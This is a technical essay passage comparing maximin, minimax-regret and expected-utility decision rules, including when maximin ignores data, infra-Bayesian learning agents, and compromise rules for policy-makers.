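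Subagent perfect minimax can only choose among plans that have the best guarantee. Suppose the agent could pay one cent at the start to receive an extra $100 if it is lucky. Paying lowers the guarantee from $1 to 99 cents, so the agent refuses. A prior over hypotheses can change this decision. If the agent assigns even 1% probability to the hypothesis that $p$ is at least one half, the offer is worth at least 50 cents on average, and the agent accepts.

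The problem returns if no hypothesis explains the good luck. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that knows hot stoves burn and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. An opponent with full control over such events would have prevented them, even if allowing them could trick the agent into touching the stove. The agent therefore has no plan for this situation and might as well touch the stove.

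An approximate explanation can be enough to prevent this. Suppose bad events happen on exactly those days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, about 61% of days. A simpler hypothesis rules out bad events only on days divisible by 4 or 9 and allows them on the other 67%. Under that hypothesis, Murphy could produce the true pattern by giving up bad events on the extra 6% of days. If the pattern tricked the agent into a serious mistake every day, Murphy would gain by producing it, so an agent with low regret must be prepared for it.

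Hypotheses that limit the average amount of bad luck might help too. But each would have to specify an averaging period, and longer and longer runs of bad luck would eventually violate all of them.

### Repeated games

Kosoy's early work on maximin agents was partly about games between equally powerful players. Bayesian learning has trouble with such games because neither player can contain an exact model of the other. A player can still have an incomplete hypothesis, for instance that the opponent never makes a move that is always worse for it than some other move.

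The main theorem covers forecasting, where the agent sees every outcome and its actions do not affect what happens next. The agent follows the maximin rule with a prior over incomplete hypotheses. If the environment satisfies one of these hypotheses, then with probability 1 the agent's expected future payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees, minus an error that shrinks to zero over time.

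In one repeated game, the agent chooses between Top and Bottom each round. Top is worth 3 if the opponent plays Left and 0 if the opponent plays Right, while Bottom is always worth 1. Right is always a worse move for the opponent than Left. If the opponent might do anything, a maximin agent plays Bottom. But an agent could instead give a 1% prior to the hypothesis that the opponent never plays Right, and 99% to the hypothesis that the opponent might do anything. It can then play Top until it first sees Right, and play Bottom from then on. Compared with always playing Bottom, this plan loses at most 1 in total under the second hypothesis and gains 2 per round under the first, so it is better if there are at least 50 rounds.

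Top and Left are the moves that remain after repeatedly removing dominated moves. Kosoy expected maximin to lead to this kind of play in general, and to Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The forecasting theorem alone doesn't establish either result, because real opponents can react to the agent's earlier moves. Removing dominated moves is also a modest goal, since in the prisoner's dilemma it leaves both players defecting when both would be better off cooperating.

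### An infra-Bayesian learner in practice

Aryal and colleagues built the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learner based on these ideas. When its hypothesis contained a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four ordinary two-armed bandits, as expected.

In another bandit problem, the first arm's chance of paying 1 lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The chances could change unpredictably at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its largest possible regret is 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always picks the first arm. Each comparison agent was a Bayesian certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of them picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second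 arm. The minimax-regret rule would lower the largest regret to about 0.19 per round by playing the second arm five times in eight.

The agent keeps choosing the second arm even if the first yields a reward more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. With only one hypothesis, the agent follows plain maximin, which results in a no-data rule.

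A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent followed the best policy, leaving the dollar whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. However, it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The "trap bandit" is a better test of learning. One arm pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the action with the highest expected payoff.

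| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, drawing a world at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were real, did about as badly with the wrong prior.

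The infra-Bayesian agent did use its data. In safe worlds it learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because the better arm is the one that might be a trap. Judging by the regrets, it seems to have chosen the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds. It kept avoiding the better arm however many rounds passed without a catastrophe, because it had no prior probability of a safe world to update.

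The Bayesian agent's failure in risky worlds depended on an extreme prior. The figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses the agent 9.6 on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses it 0.4. A Bayesian who knew which arm was better would avoid it if the probability of a risky world exceeded 4%. The experiment makes a good case for caution when a prior might be badly wrong, but a moderately cautious prior would have prevented most of the loss.

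The implementation handles only problems with a few outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and no changing state. Its regret bounds grow linearly with time, unlike those of Kosoy and Pathak. Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems and multi-step decisions to future work.

### What lies outside the hypotheses

Critics of the theory doubt that an agent should choose its plans by their worst case at all. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans every action around that. If the truth may lie outside the agent's hypotheses, the agent doesn't know the real worst case any more than it knows the real average.

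Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, learn that it holds and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn. Kosoy adds that a Bayesian agent with limited computing power has to falsely assume that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties it can exploit.

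This is a good answer to the stroke example, but the agent still has no guarantee if the environment violates all its hypotheses. Its builders could cover every environment by adding a hypothesis that allows anything to happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible payoff. Any useful guarantee therefore has to come from narrower hypotheses that are true.

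## When maximin uses data, and how it compares with expected utility

Small changes to a problem, such as a less symmetrical payoff table, a status quo with a known payoff, or one maze without a solution, have repeatedly determined whether maximin uses the data. In finite problems where the decision-maker can randomise and plans before seeing the data, a rule that ignores the data is maximin exactly when two conditions hold for some weighting: the weighting is least favourable both with and without the data, and the data would be worth nothing to an expected-utility agent who held that weighting as her prior.

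### Deriving the condition

Let $W$ be the set of allowed weightings, closed and convex. The highest payoff available to an agent with prior $w$ is $B_0(w)$ if she acts without the data and $B_1(w)$ if she sees them first:

$$B_0(w) = \max_a \sum_i w_i u_i(a), \qquad B_1(w) = \sum_x \max_a \sum_i w_i P_i(x)\, u_i(a).$$

By Good's theorem, $B_1(w)$ is at least $B_0(w)$, and the difference is the value of the data to her. By the minimax theorem, the best guarantee of any no-data rule is $v_0$, the minimum of $B_0$ over $W$, and the best guarantee of any plan is $v_1$, the minimum of $B_1$ over $W$. Some no-data rule is therefore maximin among all plans exactly when $v_0 = v_1$.

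Suppose the two are equal, and let $w^*$ be least favourable with the data. Then

$$v_0 \;\le\; B_0(w^*) \;\le\; B_1(w^*) \;=\; v_1 \;=\; v_0,$$

so all these numbers are the same. That makes $w^*$ least favourable without the data as well, and makes the data worthless to an agent who holds it. Conversely, if some weighting has these properties, then $v_0 = B_0(w^*) = B_1(w^*) = v_1$, and the best no-data rule is maximin.

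It is enough to check the weightings that are least favourable without the data. If the data are worthless at one of them, $v_1$ cannot exceed $v_0$, and since $v_1$ is never lower than $v_0$, the two are equal. The data are worthless at a weighting when the same action is best after every observation that could occur under that weighting.

In the urn problem from the first section, the only least-favourable prior when the ball isn't seen puts probability 3/8 on urn 1. At that prior, seeing the ball cuts the expected loss from 3.75 to 1.875, so no maximin plan ignores it. Taylor's symmetrical signal table shows why the condition requires only one suitable weighting. Without the signal, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the first function is least favourable. A signal that is right 55% of the time is worth 0.12 at a weight of 0.6 but nothing at 0.5, and the zero value at 0.5 is enough to make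 ignoring the signal a maximin choice.

The form of the evidence can matter more than its quantity. Suppose this 55% signal is perfect one time in ten and pure noise otherwise. If the agent can tell which kind she has received, she can follow the perfect signals and take the compromise the rest of the time, which guarantees $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.2$ instead of 3. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) studies a maximin decision-maker who can choose both the form and the size of an experiment, and proves that each extra unit of information is then worth no more than the one before. So if a large experiment would help her, some small one would too.

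### Required neglect and mere ties

When the condition holds, some no-data rule is maximin, but other plans may tie with it. Every maximin plan is a best choice under every weighting that is least favourable with the data. If one of those weightings makes every observation possible, and the same action is strictly best after every observation, then always taking that action is the only maximin plan.

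This happened to the planner with a safe status quo, and to the agent with the lopsided signal table at any accuracy below 100%. A perfect signal produces a tie in the second case, because if the second function is certain to be right, the signal for the first never arrives. When two treatments might both cure no one, every action ties under the least-favourable weighting.

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, found that minimax can require ignoring the data in a problem like those central banks face. A policy-maker sets one or more instruments to move several outcomes, such as unemployment and inflation, towards their targets. She has noisy, normally distributed estimates of each instrument's effects, and her loss is a weighted sum of the squared distances between outcomes and targets. With at least two targets, the only minimax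 rule is to do nothing, regardless of the estimates.

A case with one instrument shows why. Suppose two outcomes each need to rise by 1, so doing nothing always has a loss of 2. In one possible state, each unit of the instrument raises the first outcome by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Setting the instrument to $a$ then gives a loss of

$$(1-a)^2 + (1+a)^2 = 2 + 2a^2,$$

which exceeds 2 unless $a$ is zero. Normal errors can produce any estimate in any state, so a rule that ever acts will sometimes act in this one. With a single target this cannot happen, because an instrument with any effect on the outcome can move it the right way.

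### What the data determine in each case

The condition takes the objectives and the allowed weightings as fixed. It applies directly to the examples of the signal, the trial and the patient's address. The address example also falls under the independence requirement in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, which is a special case of the condition because independent data don't help anyone decide.

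In other cases the data change the decision problem. An expert's record can set a baseline that changes the payoffs, or rule out some weightings. Training data are used to measure the losses that a model is supposed to reduce. A decision-maker can therefore satisfy the condition for a no-data rule and still rely a good deal on earlier data.

| Case | Data determine under maximin | Under minimax regret | Under expected utility |
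|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, symmetrical payoffs | Which function to serve, above 60% accuracy | The same | The odds on each function |
| Signal, lopsided payoffs | Nothing below 100% accuracy | Which function to serve | The odds on each function |
| Expert as baseline | The scores to beat | Nothing | The odds on each set of weights |
| Expert as evidence | Which weights to guard against | Which weights to guard against | The odds on each set of weights |
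| Trial against a safe status quo | Nothing | Whether to adopt | Whether to adopt |
| Address with unknown bearing | Nothing | Nothing | Depends on the prior |
| Training losses by group | The compromise between the worst-off groups | The compromise between groups with the most avoidable loss | A compromise between all groups |
| Mazes, some unsolvable | Nothing, since all policies tie | Which goal to pursue | Which goal to pursue, if training is exact |
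| Infra-Bayesian agent | Which hypothesis holds | Not studied | Chances within each hypothesis too |

Switching to regret helps most in the rows where the highest achievable score on one objective is low, such as the second signal table and the mazes. It doesn't help in the address row, because the least-favourable prior there is balanced under either rule.

### The case for expected utility

The usual argument for expected utility starts from the independence axiom. If an agent prefers option $f$ to option $g$, the axiom requires her to prefer a lottery between $f$ and some third option $h$ to the same lottery with $g$ in place of $f$. Her choice between the lotteries matters only if she doesn't get $h$, and in that case she is choosing between $f$ and $g$.

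Maximin violates this. Let $f$ be a sure payoff of 1, $g$ be (4, 0) and $h$ be (0, 4). Maximin prefers $f$ to $g$ because its minimum payoff is 1 rather than 0. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets $h$ or her own choice. The expected payoffs are (2, 2) if she chooses $g$ and (0.5, 2.5) if she chooses $f$, so maximin now prefers $g$.

A defender of maximin can answer that $g$ and $h$ hedge each other, since each pays off when the other doesn't. But once the coin has landed against $h$, it no longer hedges $g$, and she prefers $f$ again. If she expects to change her mind like this, her guarantee is only 0.5, and she would give up as much as 1.5 to commit to a choice before the coin lands. An expected-utility agent prefers $g$ whenever her weight on the first objective is above 1/4, both before and after the toss.

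The doctor who learned a patient's address had the same problem. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* credits Wakker with showing how violations of independence can make an agent averse to information. The paper identifies being forced to act on what one learns as a second source of harm. If the agent with the lopsided table had to follow the 90% signal, her guarantee would fall from 1 to 0.9.

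Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Knightian uncertainty* that maximin doesn't even provide caution. In Soares's Game of Drawers, the player must pick drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes they face.

| Box | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (worth $3 on average) | Gain $2 |
| 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (worth $5 on average) | Gain $10 |

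Maximin selects drawer A because its worst expected payoff is $3, compared with $2 for drawer B, even though drawer A loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. The rule considers the worst case for the box but averages over all other uncertainty, however risky the gamble. Someone who maximises expected money at even odds chooses drawer B, which is worth $6 on average, compared with $4 for drawer A.

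The example is fair, but it shows only that maximin doesn't protect against risks with known probabilities, and its defenders needn't claim that it does. Someone who maximises expected money would also take drawer A if she were more than 5/6 sure of facing box 1. Soares's remedy is to build caution into her utilities. If a $1,000 loss counts for enough, she avoids drawer A, and so does a maximin agent with the same utilities.

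A second example works less well. An agent knows that a tennis match is over and that her probability for one player should be either 0 or 1, but not which. Soares argues that maximin would make her refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of her choice. That is true if she has to name a player, but not if she can toss a coin to decide whom to back. She then has an even chance of winning the bet whoever won the match, so under maximin she should take it.

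The objection most relevant to data is that maximin agents must play defensively "forever, no matter how hard nature tries to do them favors". An expected-utility agent can learn whether a situation is hostile and become cautious or relax accordingly. An agent using plain maximin with a fixed set of weightings does neither, as the planner who refuses every trial result shows. The objection applies to an infra-Bayesian agent only within each hypothesis.

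### The case for maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave maximin its own axiomatic basis. They begin with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to be indifferent between colours within each urn, but they prefer to bet $100 on urn A. No single probability of drawing red from urn B explains this, because if it were below 1/2, people would prefer to bet on black from urn B.

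Their theorem concerns preferences over "acts", which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. It uses six axioms.

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
2. Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, does not change which she prefers (certainty independence).
3. If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixtures of $f$ and $h$ are better than $g$ and some are worse.
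4. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. If she is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).
6. She strictly prefers some act to another.

The first five axioms hold exactly when she ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The sixth makes that set unique. Certainty independence replaces the full independence axiom, and the earlier example doesn't violate it because mixing with a constant act provides no hedge. Mixing $f$ and $g$ equally with a sure payoff of 3 gives (2, 2) and (3.5, 1.5), so the mixture with $f$ still ranks higher.

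People sometimes read too much into the theorem. The set of priors may contain only one, in which case the agent maximises expected utility. The axioms don't require her to consider every possible weighting, and most of the no-data rules in this subject come from using that extreme set. The axioms quoted here also concern a single choice, so they don't settle how she should update. Even Ellsberg's urns give maximin weaker support if she can randomise. If she tosses a coin to pick her colour, a bet on urn B has exactly a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to prefer urn A.

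A more practical argument is that many decision-makers have no prior they could defend. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, criticizes "incredible certitude" in policy analysis, where researchers make exact predictions from assumptions that nobody has reason to believe. A worst-case guarantee holds without such assumptions. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) grants that Bayesian decisions may be compelling given a credible prior, but notes that a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state. This supports minimizing maximum regret rather than maximin, which guarantees only a minimum payoff that can be very low.

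Defenders of expected utility reply that maximin relies on a hidden prior, which in the trial assigns probability 1 to the new treatment being worse. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, raise a related problem for planners who list future scenarios. When the decision consists of $n$ numbers chosen from a convex set, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the minimax answer, so an arbitrary choice of scenarios replaces arbitrary probabilities. The model that had to predict one number for three groups is an example with $n=1$, where only the two outer groups mattered.

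Maximin is easiest to defend when the opponent is real. In the small game with payoffs (4, 0) and (0, 2), an agent with a fixed even prior always plays A. An opponent who knows this picks the second objective every time, so she gets 0, when playing A at random one time in three would have guaranteed her an average of 4/3. Soares agrees that the agent should be cautious here but denies that she needs a new rule. If she believes that the opponent will respond to her plan, maximising expected utility leads her to the same mixture.

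That reply assumes she recognises the opponent in time. In the previous section's trap bandit, Bayesian agents with an overconfident prior often hit the trap before they could learn to avoid it, though this is more a reason to avoid overconfidence than a reason to use maximin. Still, someone who knows her priors tend to be overconfident has a reason to rely on them less. Soares similarly recommends worst-case thinking to humans as a heuristic but rejects it for ideal reasoners.

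### Smaller sets of weightings

The simplest remedy is to exclude some weightings, and a slight restriction can be enough. Maximin ignored the 90% signal in the lopsided table because the first function could have zero weight. If that weight must exceed 1/28, or about 3.6%, maximin follows the signal. For the signal that is right 99.9% of the time, a minimum weight just above 1/2998 is enough. In the trial against a safe status quo, requiring a weight of at least 1% on the better state also makes maximin use the results.

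The minimum needs a justification, and the guarantee no longer covers weightings below it. Anderson and Zachary suggest constraints that may be easier to justify than numbers, such as requiring an extreme scenario to be no more likely than the core scenario it came from. In the three-group example, requiring the middle group to count at least as much as each outer group moves the prediction from 5 to about 4.6, or to 5.4 if the middle group's mean is 9 instead of 1. The 980 neglected examples then have a little influence.

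Another approach is to let the data determine the set over which the worst case is taken. Updating every prior won't do this if all priors are allowed. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* notes that the updated set still contains every prior whenever each state could have produced the data. The paper instead considers taking the worst case over a set fixed separately for each result, such as a confidence region. The planner then never wants to abandon her plan after seeing the data.

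Suppose a treatment has an unknown cure rate and the status quo cures 50% of patients. Maximin over an ordinary 95% confidence interval adopts the treatment when the interval's lower end exceeds 50%, which takes about 60 recoveries in 100. This rule amounts to a conventional significance test, so it uses the data but shares the test's bias towards the status quo. Its guarantee also fails whenever the interval excludes the true cure rate. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) identifies sets of priors for which a more informative experiment is always at least as valuable, even when the agent judges each option by its worst case after seeing the result. People whose uncertainty is described by such a set have no incentive to avoid information.

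A penalty can replace the abrupt boundary between allowed and forbidden distributions. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) study criteria that subtract a penalty from the expected loss under implausible distributions before taking the worst case. The expected loss under any distribution is then at most the criterion's value plus that distribution's penalty, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the penalty grows. Such gradual penalties violate certainty independence, which in their setting holds only for penalties that are zero inside a set and infinite outside it.

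### Regret and irrelevant options

Minimax regret makes use of the trial, but it also makes the choice depend on options that nobody would take. In the small game, minimax regret plays A with probability 2/3. Adding an option C worth (−10, 4) raises the best payoff under the second objective from 2 to 4. This raises the regret of A and B under that objective by 2, so the probability of A falls to 1/3, even though C is never played. Adding C doesn't change the choice between A and B under plain maximin or expected utility.

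Anderson and Zachary warn that this invites gaming when a planner chooses among projects from competing firms, because the firm behind B could submit C as a decoy. As a reason to tolerate the problem, they report a simulation with three decisions, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, in which minimax regret had an average cost of 0.3286, compared with 0.3429 for minimax cost. Minimising average cost directly would give 0.325, so minimax regret came much closer to the minimum than minimax cost did.

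Minimax regret can also mishandle strong evidence. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* repeats an example of Stoye's in which 550 of 1,000 patients recover on one treatment and 99 of 100 on another. Stoye's minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by adding its own successes to the other's failures. The first treatment scores 551 (550 + 1) and the second 549 (99 + 450), so the planner picks the one with the 55% success rate.

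Fair coin tosses would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, so this mistake hardly affects the rule's expected regret. The same paper also finds milder disagreements with a standard test that have a non-negligible chance of occurring, especially when success rates are near 0 or 1.

In another of its examples, a planner has two studies from abroad, with estimates of 5 and −0.05 and a standard error of 1 each. The effect at home may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population and by up to 1 from that in the second's. Minimax regret uses only the second study and rejects the policy, although the first suggests a positive effect at home even after allowing for sampling error and the possible difference between populations. The general condition explains this if we apply it to one study at a time. Nature can set the effect in the first population to zero whether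 the policy would help or harm at home, and the first study then adds nothing to the second.

Minimax regret helps the policy-maker with several targets even less. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with at least two targets and two instruments, doing nothing is the only minimax-regret rule too. Part of the reason is that the instruments' effects may be tiny. Someone who knew the effects could still hit the target with an enormous action, but estimates of them would be almost pure noise, so no rule could guarantee regret below the full initial miss. Doing nothing never has more regret than that.

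### Weighting priors by how well they fit

Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, keep a set of priors and use evidence to weight them. After an observation $E$, each prior's weight is the probability it gave $E$ divided by the highest probability that any prior in the set gave $E$. For each act, the agent multiplies the expected regret under each prior by that prior's weight, then chooses the act whose largest product is smallest.

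In their example, a robot falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten have broken, and the client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for a new batch, or stop and check. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the hypothesis that ten are broken gets a weight of about 0.39 (0.35/0.9).

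| Action | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Largest regret before the report | Largest weighted regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

If the robot must pick a single action, it chooses to check before the report and to continue after it. If it updated each hypothesis separately, it would still choose to check even if the first 990 cupcakes were intact, because each hypothesis would still assign probability 1 to its own number. When observations come from a stable source, the weights concentrate on the priors closest to the truth, and the rule converges to expected utility.

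This comes close to the expected-utility rule in other ways. With two possible states, two actions and no randomising, equal starting weights lead to the same choice as an even prior. Choosing equal weights is still a judgement. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand can still determine the decision if its regret is more than a thousand times larger than the others'. The choice also still depends on irrelevant options.

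### Compromises between a prior and the worst case

A decision-maker who partly trusts her prior can use it within limits. Rules of this kind date from the early 1950s. Leonid Hurwicz's weighs the worst case against the best case, and Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann's weighs the worst case against the average. One version considers only plans whose guaranteed payoff is within a set tolerance of the maximin value, and picks the one with the highest average payoff under the prior. With even odds and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent with the lopsided table follows the 90% signal. In the trial, the decision-maker can adopt the treatment after more than 60 recoveries with even a very small tolerance.

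Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, offer a rule with a guarantee on both sides. A planner has an estimate of a policy's effect and can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for a second study. Under minimax regret, she decides at once if the estimate is at least $\tau_M$ standard errors from zero, and otherwise pays for the study. If she has a prior that is symmetric around zero, the expected-utility rule has the same form with a different threshold, $\tau_\pi$. The compromise gives the prior a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and uses the threshold $\tau_\lambda$ that solves

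$$\Phi(\tau_\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Phi(\tau_M) + \lambda\,\Phi(\tau_\pi),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. This averages the two rules' significance levels. If the thresholds are 1.96 and 1, the levels are 5% and 32%, and $\lambda = 1/2$ gives a level of about 18% and a threshold of 1.33.

Let $M(\tau)$ be the largest regret of the rule with threshold $\tau$ and $B(\tau)$ its average regret under the prior. Then

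$$M(\tau_\lambda) - M(\tau_M) \le \lambda\,[M(\tau_\pi) - M(\tau_M)],$$

$$B(\tau_\lambda) - B(\tau_\pi) \le (1-\lambda)\,[B(\tau_M) - B(\tau_\pi)].$$

With $\lambda = 1/2$, the planner gets at least half of the improvement that the prior offers and at most half of the extra worst-case regret from relying fully on the prior.

A lottery between the two plans gives the same guarantee in any problem. If she follows the expected-utility plan with probability $\lambda$ and the minimax-regret plan otherwise, her average regret is the weighted average of the two plans' average regrets, and her largest regret is at most the weighted average of their largest regrets. Epanomeritakis and Viviano add a rule that doesn't leave the choice of plan to chance. Their rule works because the largest regret is a convex function of the significance level. Their symmetry assumption is restrictive, though, because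 it means the prior can affect whether she pays for more evidence but can never favour adopting the policy over rejecting it.

For the policy-maker with several targets, Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the expected-utility rule with a very diffuse prior, which they call the cautious rule. It shrinks the action when the estimates are noisy. Suppose a single outcome needs to rise by 1 and the instrument's estimated effect is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.5. Taking the estimate at face value means setting the instrument to 10. The cautious rule sets it to

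$$\frac{0.1}{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.38.$$

With one instrument and at least two targets, they find analytically and numerically that the cautious rule's worst-case loss is at most 10.4% above that of doing nothing. That extra loss seems small given that the rule can learn from data. When the estimates are precise, the rule approaches the best possible action, which doing nothing never does. However, the worst case is sensitive to bias in the estimates, so they advise policy-makers to prefer noisy but unbiased estimates to precise ones that may be somewhat biased.
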